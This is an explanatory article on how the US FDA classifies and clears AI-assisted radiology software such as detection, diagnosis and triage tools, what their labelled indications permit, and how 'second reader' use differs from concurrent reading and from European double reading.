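# AI "second reader" tools in radiology: how the FDA clears them and what their labels allow

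## How medical imaging software reaches the US market

In the United States, software that finds, measures or grades abnormalities on medical images is generally regulated as a medical device. To sell it, a company must meet the requirements of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of drugs and devices, and most such software needs FDA review first. Most of these products assist radiologists, the physicians who specialise in interpreting images. One kind, the "second reader", shows its output only after the radiologist has finished reading the study alone. How much a hospital can infer from a tool being legally on sale depends on how the tool reached the market and the purpose for which the FDA allowed it.

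### From scan to report

A study starts when a clinician orders an examination, such as a chest CT, and gives a reason for it. A technologist takes the images, the scanner's own software turns the raw signal into pictures, and the study appears on a worklist, the queue from which radiologists pick their next case. The radiologist opens the study, checks the reason for the examination, puts any earlier studies alongside, and looks through the images for abnormalities. The radiologist also has to judge how worrying each finding is and what should happen next, since a spot on a lung may be a scar, a blood vessel seen end-on or a cancer. The radiologist then dictates a report, which usually ends with a short conclusion called the impression, and signs it.

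Software can be used at nearly every point in this sequence. It can clean up the images, move a suspected brain bleed to the top of the worklist, mark places that may be abnormal, score a finding the radiologist has already picked out, or draft text for the report. The FDA sorts these functions into separate device types with separate rules. Timing also matters, because a mark can steer the radiologist's search if it appears before they have looked, but afterwards it can only change an existing reading.

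### When software is a device

The FDA can regulate software only if its function meets the definition of "device" in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. In the 21st Century Cures Act, Congress removed several functions from that definition, including administrative support for health care facilities, electronic patient records, and the storage, transfer or display of certain data (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). Congress also excluded clinical decision support software that gives recommendations to professionals and lets them independently review the basis for those recommendations.

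That last exclusion does not extend to software intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, even though the radiologist can always look at the image. The FDA therefore has authority over a program that marks nodules on a chest CT, but a program that only passes the same CT from one computer to another can fall outside that authority. It makes no difference whether the program runs on its own or is built into a scanner.

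### Three classes, three routes

Congress created the present system in 1976, with three classes based on how much control a device needs before the FDA can have "reasonable assurance" that it is safe and effective. Class I devices need only general controls, which apply to every device and include registration, adverse event reporting and rules on manufacturing quality. Class II devices need more, and the FDA knows enough about them to write special controls, which are requirements specific to the device type, such as performance testing or particular warnings. Class III is for devices for which these controls would not suffice and which support life, matter greatly in preventing harm to health, or could pose an unreasonable risk. In radiology, *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, an index of FDA device types by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, lists the gamma camera in Class I and the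 MRI system in Class II. Most AI-enabled devices are in Class II, according to the Congressional Research Service.

By default, a new device is in Class III, the strictest class, and it stays there unless its maker gets it moved to a lower one.

Medical imaging software usually reaches the US market through a 510(k), named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker must notify the FDA at least 90 days before it plans to sell the device and show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally sold, called the predicate. If the FDA agrees, it clears the new device, which is placed in the predicate's class and must meet the requirements that come with it, including any special controls.

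Where no suitable predicate exists and the risk is low or moderate, the maker can request De Novo classification. It must show that general controls, alone or with special controls, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. A successful request creates a new device type, and later products can use the first one as their predicate. The printed regulation may appear long afterward. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the FDA issued a final order, with an effective date of 22 December 2023, placing software that predicts how tissue responds after ablation (the deliberate destruction of tissue, for instance by heat) in Class II.

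Devices that stay in Class III go through premarket approval (PMA). The maker has no predicate to rely on and must prove safety and effectiveness with evidence on the device itself, which ordinarily includes clinical data.

Nearly all AI-enabled medical devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, where the test is substantial equivalence. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, found 1,614 entries on the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices in September 2026: 1,553 had come through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through PMA.

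### Substantial equivalence, step by step

The FDA's 2014 guidance, *The 510(k) Program*, breaks the substantial equivalence test into a series of decisions. A company might, for example, seek clearance for a new program that marks possible nodules on chest CT.

1. **Is there a valid predicate?** The company needs a device that is legally on the market and does not require a PMA. An older nodule-marking program that the FDA has already cleared will do. The predicate does not have to be recent.
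2. **Do the two have the same intended use?** Both programs help radiologists find lung nodules on CT, so they do. If the new program were meant to choose a cancer treatment, the comparison would end here.
3. **Do they have the same technological characteristics?** Probably not. The old program may rely on hand-written rules and the new one on a neural network. A difference at this step does not sink the application.
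4. **Do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness?** A different question is one that did not apply to the predicate and that poses a significant concern. With both programs the main worries are missed nodules and false marks, so the company can argue that the questions are the same. The FDA rarely turns a device down at this point.
5. **Do the data show equivalence?** The FDA first asks whether the test methods are acceptable, then whether the results show the new program to be as safe and effective as the predicate.

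A device must pass the first four decisions by comparison with a single predicate. The FDA does not allow a "split predicate", in which a company cites one product for its intended use and another, with a different intended use, for its technology. A company may cite several predicates that share an intended use, and at the fifth step it may also cite a "reference device" to justify a test method.

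The amount of evidence needed for the last step varies. By law, the FDA must consider the least burdensome way to resolve the question, so it first asks whether a description of the device is enough, then whether bench or analytical tests are enough, and turns to clinical data when they are not. A description alone is enough for very few applications. For software that assists a radiologist, the evidence often includes a reader study, in which clinicians interpret the same cases with and without the program.

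If a device fails 510(k) review because it has no valid predicate, has a new intended use or raises different safety questions, it stays in Class III and the company must turn to De Novo or PMA. If it fails only because the data are weak, the company can submit a new 510(k) with better data.

The method's weak point is that it is comparative. The FDA maintains, with some justification, that safety and effectiveness underlie every equivalence decision, but it also acknowledges relying in part on its earlier conclusions about the predicate. A clearance therefore establishes that the nodule program is about as good as another nodule program. Equivalence alone does not show whether patients do better when radiologists use either one.

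There is decent evidence that 510(k) reviewers catch poor testing. In April 2026 the FDA refused a petition from the company Harrison.ai to exempt several types of radiology AI from 510(k) review under certain conditions. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that, by the agency's account, it had over several years put every 510(k) under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis on hold, each time for reasons that included problems with the performance testing or its results. Many of those companies already had an authorised product of the same kind. The FDA added that holding a clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient" in the processes behind the cleared device, let alone those that a future one would need. This gives buyers a reason not to treat a company's earlier clearances as a credential.

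### Why "cleared" is not "approved"

Strictly speaking, the FDA *clears* a device through a 510(k), *grants* a De Novo request and *approves* a PMA. Under 21 CFR 807.97, a finding of substantial equivalence, the basis for 510(k) clearance, "does not in any way denote official approval of the device". A company that gives the impression that its device is officially approved because it has a 510(k) is misbranding it, which the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act prohibits.

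Everyday usage of "approved" is much looser. Mesko's title calls all 1,600-odd devices "FDA-Approved", as do trade headlines, but Mesko counted only 21 that went through premarket approval.

### Intended use, indications and labelling

The second decision in the equivalence test depends on *intended use*, which the FDA defines as the general purpose or function of a device. *Indications for use* are narrower and describe the disease or condition the device will diagnose, treat or prevent, and the patients it is for. The intended use of the imaginary program is to help radiologists detect lung nodules. Its indications might limit it to adults and to CT scans taken without contrast dye. For some simple tools, such as a scalpel indicated for cutting tissue, the two are the same.

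A new indication can fit within an existing intended use, but some changes are large enough to create a new intended use. The FDA pays particular attention to moves from diagnosis to screening, from one part of the body to another, or from adults to children. It asks whether the change raises a safety or effectiveness issue that the predicate did not, or makes an existing concern significantly worse. In one FDA example, a surgical device is cleared to ablate heart tissue. If the maker wants to market a similar device to treat atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, the FDA considers this a new intended use and requires a PMA or an alternative. Evidence that the device can destroy tissue does not show whether destroying it in the pattern used for atrial fibrillation helps the patient.

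*Labelling* is the written material that accompanies a device, including its instructions, warnings and performance summary. In a 510(k), the statute requires the FDA to determine intended use from the labelling the maker proposes, so the maker's wording sets the terms of the comparison. If the FDA sees a reasonable likelihood that people will use the device for another purpose and that this could cause harm, it can clear the device with limitations.

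The clearance covers only those terms. In its standard clearance letter, the FDA finds the device equivalent "for the indications for use stated in the enclosure". The same wording appears in its letter for the *FemVue® Controlled Saline-Air Device (FSA-300)*, which has no AI.

Imaging software of this kind is also normally prescription-only. Under 21 CFR 801.109, a prescription device is one that is safe to use only under the supervision of a licensed practitioner, because of its potential for harm, the way it is used or the other measures its use requires. The maker may sell it only to such practitioners or on their order, so a hospital can buy a nodule program but a patient cannot. A doctor does not have to write a prescription each time the software runs, and prescription status is not a measure of the software's accuracy.

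### How to measure accuracy

Performance summaries rely on a few measures, which an example with ten mammograms can illustrate. Suppose a program gives each mammogram a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The four mammograms from women with cancer score 92, 81, 64 and 35, and the six from women without cancer score 70, 48, 30, 22, 15 and 9. If a woman's mammogram scores above 60, the clinic calls her back for more tests.

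*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. Three of the four cancers score above 60, so sensitivity is 75%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom the test does not flag, here five of six, or 83%. The *recall rate* is the share of everyone examined who is called back, here four of ten, or 40%.

All three depend on the cut-off. If the clinic lowers it to 33, the program catches every cancer, but specificity drops to 67% and the recall rate climbs to 60%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off. The *area under the curve* (AUC) summarizes it in one number, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. The ten mammograms make 24 pairs of one woman with cancer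 and one without. The woman with cancer scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUC is 21/24, or 0.875. Perfect separation would give an AUC of 1, and random scoring would give 0.5.

Software with a good AUC can still produce many false alarms. Suppose the clinic keeps the cut-off of 60 and screens 1,000 women, five of whom have cancer. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it will recall about 170 women, only about four of whom will have cancer. Only the patient population has changed, which is one reason the FDA pays attention when software moves from diagnosis to screening.

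### How many products there are

Of the 1,614 entries Mesko counted, 1,230 (76%) are in radiology. The entries come from the FDA's update of 4 September 2026, which covers decisions through 29 June, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Radiology was the lead specialty for 135 of the 181 decisions dated 2026.

The FDA authorised an average of 1.8 AI devices a year from 1995 to 2014 and 264 a year from 2023 to 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, a report on a study in the journal *Cureus*. Carey reports at least 255 clearances in 2025 for radiology alone. The total for a given year can rise later because the FDA sometimes adds older devices to its list. MedTech Dive counted 331 devices of all kinds for 2025 in the March 2026 version, and the September version has 335.

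These figures are less reliable than they look because the list is not comprehensive, as FDA cautions on its page, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. Staff find devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries and by device classification, so they can miss a product whose summary contains no such terms.

The radiology total also overstates the number of second readers, because it includes scanners with built-in AI and software that only improves the image, as well as programs that help a radiologist interpret it. Innolitics reviewed the 86 AI devices, across all specialties, that the FDA authorised between April and June 2026 and found that 23 were AI embedded in imaging systems, sensors and other equipment. The number of products that help someone read a scan is therefore well below 1,230, but the specialty totals do not show by how much.

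## The device types into which imaging AI is sorted

Much of the software that helps radiologists interpret scans belongs to four device types. These account for about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's AI list, according to Harrison.ai's press release, *Harrison AI submits FDA petition to increase US access*. That would be about 240 of the list's 1,614 entries. The figure is rough, since the company was asking the FDA to loosen the rules for these types and the list has grown since then. It also leaves out some detection software that the FDA classifies under another heading.

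The four types are computer-assisted detection (CADe), which marks places on an image that may be abnormal; computer-assisted diagnosis (CADx), which characterises a finding; computer-aided triage (CADt), which flags urgent studies for earlier reading; and a combined type (CADe/x), which detects and characterises. Each type has its own section in Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR). The section's first paragraph defines the type by what the software gives the clinician and what it is for. None of these definitions refers to machine learning, so a device's type does not depend on its underlying technique.

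"Second reader" is not one of the types, and the four definitions do not settle when the clinician sees the output.

### CADe: marking a place (21 CFR 892.2070)

The FDA formally calls a CADe device a "medical image analyzer". eCFR's *Diagnostic Devices*, the online text of the radiology regulations, defines it as a device that may "identify, mark, highlight, or in any other manner direct the clinicians' attention" to parts of an image that may reveal abnormalities. The output is usually a circle, an arrow or a coloured patch. The radiologist decides whether the marked spot is abnormal, what it is and what should happen to the patient.

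The definition also bars a CADe device from replacing a qualified radiologist's review, being used for triage, or recommending a diagnosis. A program that circles a spot on a mammogram is therefore no longer only a CADe device if it also labels the spot "probably malignant" or moves the mammogram up the worklist.

The regulation lists four uses: breast cancer on mammograms, breast lesions on ultrasound, lung nodules on ordinary X-rays and tooth decay on dental X-rays. The list follows the word "including", so these are presumably examples rather than a complete list. Newer CADe products can be much broader. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes CADe software that detects and localises suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. DeepHealth built it on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks.

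### How mammography software left Class III

Detection software for mammograms started in the strictest class. On 26 June 1998 the FDA approved a PMA for R2 Technology's M 1000 ImageChecker. By June 2018 it had approved 11 detection devices for mammograms, ultrasound, and chest and dental X-rays, according to its proposal in the Federal Register (2018) to move them all to Class II.

An FDA advisory panel discussed how to evaluate CADe in 2008 and 2009, and the agency issued two guidance documents on the subject in 2012. In 2015, after reviewing which Class III devices could move to a lower class, it announced that it was considering reclassifying CADe devices. The FDA's final order, *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020), took effect on 21 February 2020. Since then, companies have needed a 510(k) rather than a PMA to sell these devices.

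The FDA's main reason was that it now understood the risks well enough to write special controls for them. False marks can lead to needless scans or biopsies, and missed abnormalities can delay treatment. For both risks, the FDA relied on labelling and on testing to show that clinicians read better with the software. It also identified the risks that hospitals would use the software on the wrong patients or with incompatible scanners, that the software would fail, and that clinicians would not follow the intended reading protocol, which could lower sensitivity.

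To address that last risk, the FDA relied only on labelling, including a description of suitable user training. This matters for a second reader because, if the protocol calls for an unaided reading first, only written instructions discourage a busy radiologist from going straight to the software's marks.

The FDA also cited the safety record of the Class III devices, for which it knew of three recalls and one adverse event report since 1998. In the most recent ten years there were no adverse event reports and only one recall, of a device that a company had distributed without PMA approval. Other CADe devices, already in Class II, had no recalls. In its Federal Register proposal, the FDA treated this as evidence that the two groups had similar safety profiles and should face similar controls. It added that a 510(k) is less of a burden for manufacturers and usually gets products to patients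 sooner.

One commenter supported the change but asked for more special controls. One would have required manufacturers to collect data after launch where necessary, so that the FDA could compare performance in the clinic with the results submitted for clearance. The others were periodic retraining of clinicians and a quality assurance process to catch software that had stopped working as expected. The FDA rejected all three. It said that it had never required postmarket studies in nearly 20 years of regulating these devices and had seen no signal that they were needed. It could still order postmarket surveillance of a Class II device under certain conditions. It considered the labelling requirements sufficient without a retraining requirement, and it agreed that quality assurance was useful but left the methods to manufacturers.

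The argument about signals is weak. When a radiologist using CADe misses a cancer, the obvious explanation is human error, and few people would think to file a report about the software. The absence of reports could mean that the devices were safe, or that nobody was in a position to notice that they were not. Postmarket studies could have distinguished these two cases, but the FDA had not required any. The agency has since become less confident in postmarket monitoring. It cited the limitations of such monitoring when it refused Harrison.ai's petition in April 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

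### Image processing, and the detection software filed there (21 CFR 892.2050)

The 2020 order reclassified only the devices that were in Class III. Some detection software had always been in Class II, under a regulation for software that processes images.

That regulation, 892.2050, covers what the FDA calls a "medical image management and processing system". Such software can sharpen an image, outline a structure, line up scans from different machines, build a 3D view or take semi-automated measurements for a trained practitioner to interpret. In the current eCFR text, its special controls are voluntary technical standards, such as the DICOM format for exchanging medical images. The regulation does not require evidence that readers are more accurate with the software. In June 2026 the FDA added another type, 892.2055, for machine-learning measurement software with a built-in plan for later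 changes.

The definition of 892.2050 does not cover searching an image for disease, but the Federal Register proposal lists three groups of CADe products that the FDA already regulated under that section: lung CT (OEB), colon CT (NWE) and chest X-ray (OMJ). The three-letter labels are product codes, which the agency uses to group similar devices. The 2020 order applied to a different code, MYN, and left these products under 892.2050.

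The FDA did not explain why it had originally put programs for finding colon polyps in Class II. The likely reason is the 510(k) process. If the FDA accepted that one such program was substantially equivalent to an image-processing product already in Class II, that program would have entered Class II too, and the makers of later polyp-finding programs could have cited it in the same way.

As a result, similar programs can fall under different regulations. A program that circles lung nodules on CT can be under 892.2050, while one that circles them on an X-ray is under 892.2070, which has a much longer list of special controls. A hospital that sees "892.2050" on a clearance therefore cannot assume that the software only processes images. Nor did the CT program necessarily have an easy review, because the FDA's 2012 guidance on clinical testing covers CADe devices submitted through 510(k) as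 well as PMA.

### CADx: grading a finding (21 CFR 892.2060)

A CADx device helps the clinician judge a lesion that is already in question. It extracts information from the image and characterises the lesion, typically with a score or a category. With Koios DS for Breast, for example, a physician selects up to two ultrasound views of a lesion, and the software assigns the lesion to one of four categories from benign to probably malignant, according to Innolitics. Under the CADx definition, the clinician makes the diagnostic and patient management decisions. Unlike the CADe definition, it does not explicitly ban triage or replacing a radiologist's review.

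The first CADx device, QuantX, began as image-processing software for breast MRI, which the FDA cleared under 892.2050 on 17 May 2017. In that version, according to Innolitics' *QuantX* entry for that clearance, the radiologist selects a region, and the software outlines it and reports its volume and surface area. The maker, Quantitative Insights, submitted no clinical data.

While the FDA was still reviewing that version, the company filed a De Novo request for another, which the agency granted on 19 July. The important addition was the QI Score, a single number that a machine-learning algorithm computes from a lesion's shape and uptake of contrast dye. Innolitics' *QuantX* entry for the De Novo decision reproduces a sample screen on which a lesion has a volume of 0.137 cubic centimetres and a QI Score of 16. While the volume describes only the lesion itself, the score places it among 652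 lesions with known outcomes, 338 of them malignant, and the radiologist can call up the 45 most similar. The score bears on whether the lesion is cancerous, though it is not a probability of cancer.

The stated purpose barely changed. Both versions are "used to assist radiologists in the assessment and characterization of breast abnormalities". The main difference was the score, which required stronger evidence. This time the company submitted a study in which 19 radiologists read 111 cases, and the AUC rose from 0.71 without QuantX to 0.76 with it.

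*Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Software* (2020), the FDA order that later added the CADx type to the CFR, begins its list of risks with wrong characterisations that lead to unnecessary treatment or tests and wrong characterisations that delay care. The FDA had identified much the same harms for CADe. Yet for about two and a half years, software that graded a breast lesion was in Class II while software that only pointed to one on a mammogram was in Class III. The difference depended more on when each product first reached the FDA than on which was riskier.

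The type's full name refers to "lesions suspicious of cancer", but the FDA may not enforce that limit strictly. *From X-Rays to AI*, a handbook chapter from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, gives Brainomix 360 e-ASPECTS as an example of CADx. That product helps physicians characterise abnormal brain tissue on CT and is unrelated to cancer.

A product's name does not reliably indicate its type either. In November 2019 the FDA cleared the *QuantX Breast MRI Biopsy Guidance Plugin* as image processing software under 892.2050, but QuantX itself falls under a different regulation.

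### CADt: changing the order of work (21 CFR 892.2080)

A CADt device analyses incoming studies and notifies chosen clinicians when one that may be urgent is ready to read. It affects when clinicians look at the images, but they still do all the interpretation.

Under the definition, the device therefore may not mark, highlight or direct attention to a location in the original image, or remove cases from the reading queue. It runs alongside the standard of care, which remains the default for every case, so a study the software does not flag still gets a normal reading.

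CADt software may not mark a suspected blocked artery on the image, even though it may well have computed the location, because a mark would influence how the radiologist searches the image. The special controls for CADt require evidence of effective triage, such as a shorter wait for urgent studies, not evidence that radiologists read more accurately. Since the software leaves out the mark, its maker does not have to show how a mark would affect the reading.

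The type began on 13 February 2018, when the FDA granted a De Novo request for ContaCT, made by Viz.ai. ContaCT checks CT scans of the brain for signs of a blocked large vessel and, if it finds any, texts a stroke specialist while the first-line provider carries out the usual review. Normally the patient would wait for a radiologist to read the scan and call the specialist. The specialist can receive the alert on a phone but, as the FDA stressed when it announced the decision, still has to review the images on a clinical workstation.

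The FDA's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage* (2020) identifies two risks specific to triage. The first is that prioritizing some patients delays others. If the software flags three scans, an unflagged patient who was next in line now has three people ahead, and if the software missed that patient's stroke, the wait is longer than it would have been without the software. The second is that clinicians will use an alert, or the lack of one, to help make a diagnosis, as when a radiologist reads a scan less carefully because it arrived without an alert.

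### CADe/x: finding and naming (21 CFR 892.2090)

A CADe/x device can do what a CADe device does and also characterise what it finds, including fractures, lesions and "other disease-specific findings". It may tell the clinician whether a finding is present, where it is and what its characteristics are. The analysis informs the main diagnostic and management decisions, which the clinician makes. Under the definition, the device does not replace a clinician's complete review, or clinical judgment that considers the patient's history and the rest of the image.

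The FDA created this type on 24 May 2018 by granting a De Novo request for OsteoDetect, which identifies and highlights breaks near the wrist end of the radius, a forearm bone, on adults' X-rays. The review took 108 days, according to Innolitics' *OsteoDetect*. The classification has applied since the 2018 decision, but the FDA did not add the definition to the CFR until 13 June 2025, through its *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Computer-Assisted Detection and Diagnosis* (2025).

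Highlighting a fracture closely resembles CADe. The difference seems to be that a CADe mark points to something that "may reveal abnormalities", while OsteoDetect's highlight identifies a particular abnormality. This distinction is small, and companies have some room to choose between the two types when they design the display and write the indications. The CADe/x type also overlaps with CADx. FDA's *Product Classification* database lists CADe/x software that finds and characterises lesions suspicious for cancer. In practice, a CADx tool such as QuantX starts from a region the radiologist has selected, whereas a CADe/x tool can find the lesion itself.

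Some outputs fit none of the four types. FDA's *Product Classification* has a separate entry for software that estimates bone density from scans taken for other reasons, to help a professional decide which patients to evaluate for bone loss.

### One pneumothorax model, five products

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. A large one can collapse the lung and kill the patient, but a small one may appear on a chest X-ray only as a faint line near the top of the lung, and a fold of skin can produce a similar line.

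Suppose a company has trained a neural network that takes a chest X-ray and returns a score from 0 to 1 for how likely a pneumothorax is, along with a map of where the air seems to be. For one patient, the score is 0.91 and the map shows a thin rim above the right lung. The company could build several products on this network without retraining it.

The most limited version would be a measuring tool. The radiologist spots the pneumothorax and clicks on it, and the software uses the map to trace the rim and report its width as 2.4 centimetres. The radiologist has already detected and diagnosed the pneumothorax, so this looks like image processing under 892.2050.

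A triage product would use the score and hide the map. Because 0.91 is above the company's cut-off, the software alerts the on-call radiologist, who opens the X-ray and sees no marks on it. An X-ray that scores 0.2 keeps its place in the queue, and a radiologist still reads it. One real triage product is a2z-Omni-Triage, and *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT* (Hall, 2026) lists pneumothorax among the findings for which the FDA cleared it.

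To make a CADe product, the company would instead outline the rim and leave out the score and the name of the disease. The outline shows the radiologist where to look. If the software searches only for pneumothorax, the radiologist will still know that the outline marks a suspected pneumothorax.

If the product showed both outputs on screen, as an outline labelled "pneumothorax, 0.91", it would be CADe/x. Pneumothorax fits that type because the definition includes any disease-specific finding.

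A pneumothorax tool would fit awkwardly into the CADx type. The radiologist might click on a doubtful line and get a score to help tell a pneumothorax from a skin fold. The tool would then be characterising a finding the radiologist had already made, but the CADx regulation is for lesions suspicious of cancer. The tool's maker could cite Brainomix as a sign that the FDA is flexible. If the FDA disagreed, the maker would probably have to use the De Novo pathway.

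The same mistake by the network has different consequences in different products. Suppose it gives a small pneumothorax a score of 0.1 and an empty map. The measuring tool fails to trace something the radiologist has already found, which is a nuisance. With the triage product, the patient waits longer, but the radiologist still reads the X-ray without having seen any marks. With CADe or CADe/x, the radiologist may take the absence of an outline as reassurance and miss the pneumothorax. If the network instead mistakes a skin fold for a pneumothorax, the triage product delays other patients, while a high-confidence CADe/x label could contribute to a needless chest tube. A test of the network alone would give the same accuracy figures for all five products, so it would not reveal these differences.

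The company's claims can also change the device type, even when the picture on the screen stays the same. Software that outlines the rim is a measuring tool if the company sells it for sizing a pneumothorax that the radiologist has already found, but it is CADe if the company sells it for drawing attention to ones the radiologist might overlook.

The FDA reasoned in much the same way in 2020, when a commenter briefly described three hypothetical products and asked how they would be classified. It said software that shows marks during the clinician's standard review would likely be CADe, provided the use was one of those in the order. Software that gives a quantitative measure of disease risk would probably be CADx, and software that suggests how to prioritize the worklist would probably be CADt. The commenter gave no details of the underlying models, and the FDA did not ask for any.

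### The types compared

All five types are in Class II.

| Type | What the software may provide | What the clinician decides | Limits in the definition | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image processing (892.2050) | Enhanced images, outlines, 3D views, measurements | Whether anything is abnormal and what it means | Covers processing and measurement for a trained practitioner; some CADe products are here for historical reasons | 1998 regulation, amended in 2021 |
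| CADe (892.2070) | Marks on places that may be abnormal | Whether a mark matters, the diagnosis and the next step | May not replace a radiologist's review, triage or recommend a diagnosis | PMA from 1998; Class II from February 2020 |
| CADx (892.2060) | A score, category or other information about a lesion | The diagnosis and patient management | Covers lesions suspicious of cancer; aids characterisation only | QuantX De Novo, July 2017; in the CFR from January 2020 |
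| CADt (892.2080) | An alert that a time-sensitive study is ready | The entire interpretation | May not mark a location or remove cases from the queue; standard of care remains the default | ContaCT De Novo, February 2018; in the CFR from January 2020 |
| CADe/x (892.2090) | The presence, location and characteristics of a finding | The diagnosis and patient management | May not replace a complete review or clinical judgment | OsteoDetect De Novo, May 2018; in the CFR from June 2025 |

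## What "second reader" means in the reading room

The FDA cleared Samsung's Auto Lung Nodule Detection in 2021 and Overjet's Periapical Radiolucency Assist in 2023, both as CADe devices under 892.2070. Samsung's software marks possible nodules on chest X-rays, and the physician is supposed to read the X-ray before seeing the marks. Overjet's software outlines dark areas around the roots of teeth, which can be a sign of infection, and the dentist can see the outlines from the start. The device type allows either order. The maker proposes one in the indications and instructions, and must then show that the software helps clinicians who follow those instructions.

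The order can change how well the same software works. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), FDA's guidance for companies that test CADe devices, lists timing among the factors that may affect clinical performance, along with the shape and number of the marks and what the user knows about the abnormalities the software looks for.

### Four reading orders

Suppose a man's chest X-ray shows a 12-millimetre nodule partly hidden behind a rib. The software marks the nodule and a harmless blood vessel.

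If the software is a *second reader*, the radiologist first sees the X-ray with no marks on it. She searches both lungs and decides what she has found. She then displays the software's marks, looks again at those places and makes her final decision. If she overlooked a nodule that the software marked, she has a second chance to find it. She departs from the protocol if she displays the marks before finishing her own search, or if her first reading is only a two-second glance. The glance is harder to detect, because a computer log can record when the marks appeared but not how carefully she looked before that.

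With a *concurrent reader*, the radiologist can view the output at any time during the reading. She can open the X-ray with the marks showing, or search for a while and then switch them on. Since almost any timing is allowed, the main way to depart from the protocol is to leave the reading incomplete. The FDA suggests that makers of CADe devices warn users not to rely solely on the output and to review the entire set of images systematically. A radiologist who checks only the marks before signing the report has ignored that warning, even if she judged every mark correctly.

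*Triage* software acts before the radiologist opens the study. *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI* tested software that looks for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery. Three radiologists worked through a simulated list, which was first-in, first-out without alerts; with alerts, scans with a suspected dissection moved to the top. The software does not mark the image, and every study still needs a full reading, so a radiologist who treats an unflagged study as normal departs from the protocol. Alerts sometimes arrive too late to matter. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) tracked how often radiologists had already opened a scan when an alert for pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung) arrived.

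*The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* defines a *first reader* as software that searches the images and leaves the radiologist to make a diagnosis from the candidates it finds. She would look only at the two marked places, keep the nodule and dismiss the vessel. This could save a lot of time, but if the software did not mark the nodule, nobody would search for it. The definition in 892.2070 bars the software from replacing a qualified radiologist's review, so using a CADe device this way departs from its protocol, whatever reading order its label specifies. A concurrent reader can still become a first reader in practice, with no change to the screen, when a busy radiologist stops searching beyond the marks. Autonomous reading goes further, because no clinician interprets the study.

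The FDA uses the word "triage" in two senses. Its example of "computer-triage" in the guidance on CADe submissions is a program that picks out normal MRI scans so that no clinician has to read them, but CADt devices under 892.2080 may not do this.

### How the indications word it

In the indications that Innolitics reproduces, Samsung describes its software as helping the physician review adults' chest X-rays "as a second reader". According to the device description, this happens "only after the initial read is completed". The indications also exclude patients who have lung lesions other than nodules, which the physician will often know only after looking at the X-ray. Samsung's public summary does not explain how the workstation detects that the first reading is complete.

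Samsung's predicate was ClearRead Detect, which the FDA approved in 2001. Its indications don't use the term "second reader" and allow use "as an aid only after the physician has performed an initial interpretation". This wording is better because a physician can follow it without already knowing what the FDA means by "second reader".

According to Innolitics, Overjet describes its product as "concurrent read computer-assisted detection software" that does not replace a dentist's complete review or clinical judgement. A dentist may therefore look at the software's outlines first but must still do a complete review.

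QuantX, the software that grades breast lesions on MRI, is much harder to classify. RAPS describes it as the first CADx product intended as a second reader for breast MRI, but the phrase "second reader" does not appear in its indications, under which QuantX provides information "during image interpretation". The maker tested it as a second reader, locking the radiologists' first answers before the QuantX output appeared. But in its summary of the benefits, the FDA described QuantX as assisting users "as a concurrent read of breast MRI". When the agency checked that the manual contained an intended reading protocol, it listed instructions for opening a case, outlining a lesion, viewing its features and reporting, but did not mention an unaided reading.

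Going by the indications, a radiologist probably does not depart from the protocol if she checks the QI Score before forming her own opinion of the lesion. But the study contains no results for radiologists who worked that way, so the accuracy figures describe a more careful use than the indications require. A hospital that relied on the textbook description would have assumed that the indications required the same use the study tested.

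### The European second reader

Many European breast screening programmes use *double reading*, in which two radiologists interpret each mammogram independently. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, usually by another reader or a panel. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* notes that programmes vary a good deal in how they arbitrate and in what readers can see of each other's work.

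In this setting, "AI as a second reader" often means that software replaces one of the two people. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers simulated this replacement using past screening decisions. Human readings before arbitration would have fallen from 249,916 to 133,943. Arbitration readings would have risen from 7,740 to 12,408 because the software and the remaining reader disagreed more often. The researchers estimated a net saving in reader time of 32.1%.

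The FDA uses "second reader" quite differently, to mean something that adds a second look after the first without removing any human reading. The agency also treats double reading as a separate arrangement, and its guidance lists reading by two clinicians as a possible comparison for testing second-reader software.

The confusion over "second reader" matters in the United States because one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. Under European double reading, a clinic with 10,000 mammograms a year needs 20,000 human readings, and software that replaces one reader cuts that to 10,000. An American clinic with the same volume starts at 10,000. With a second reader in the FDA's sense, it still needs all 10,000, plus time to look at the software's marks. If the software replaced a reader, as it might in a European programme, no human readings would be left.

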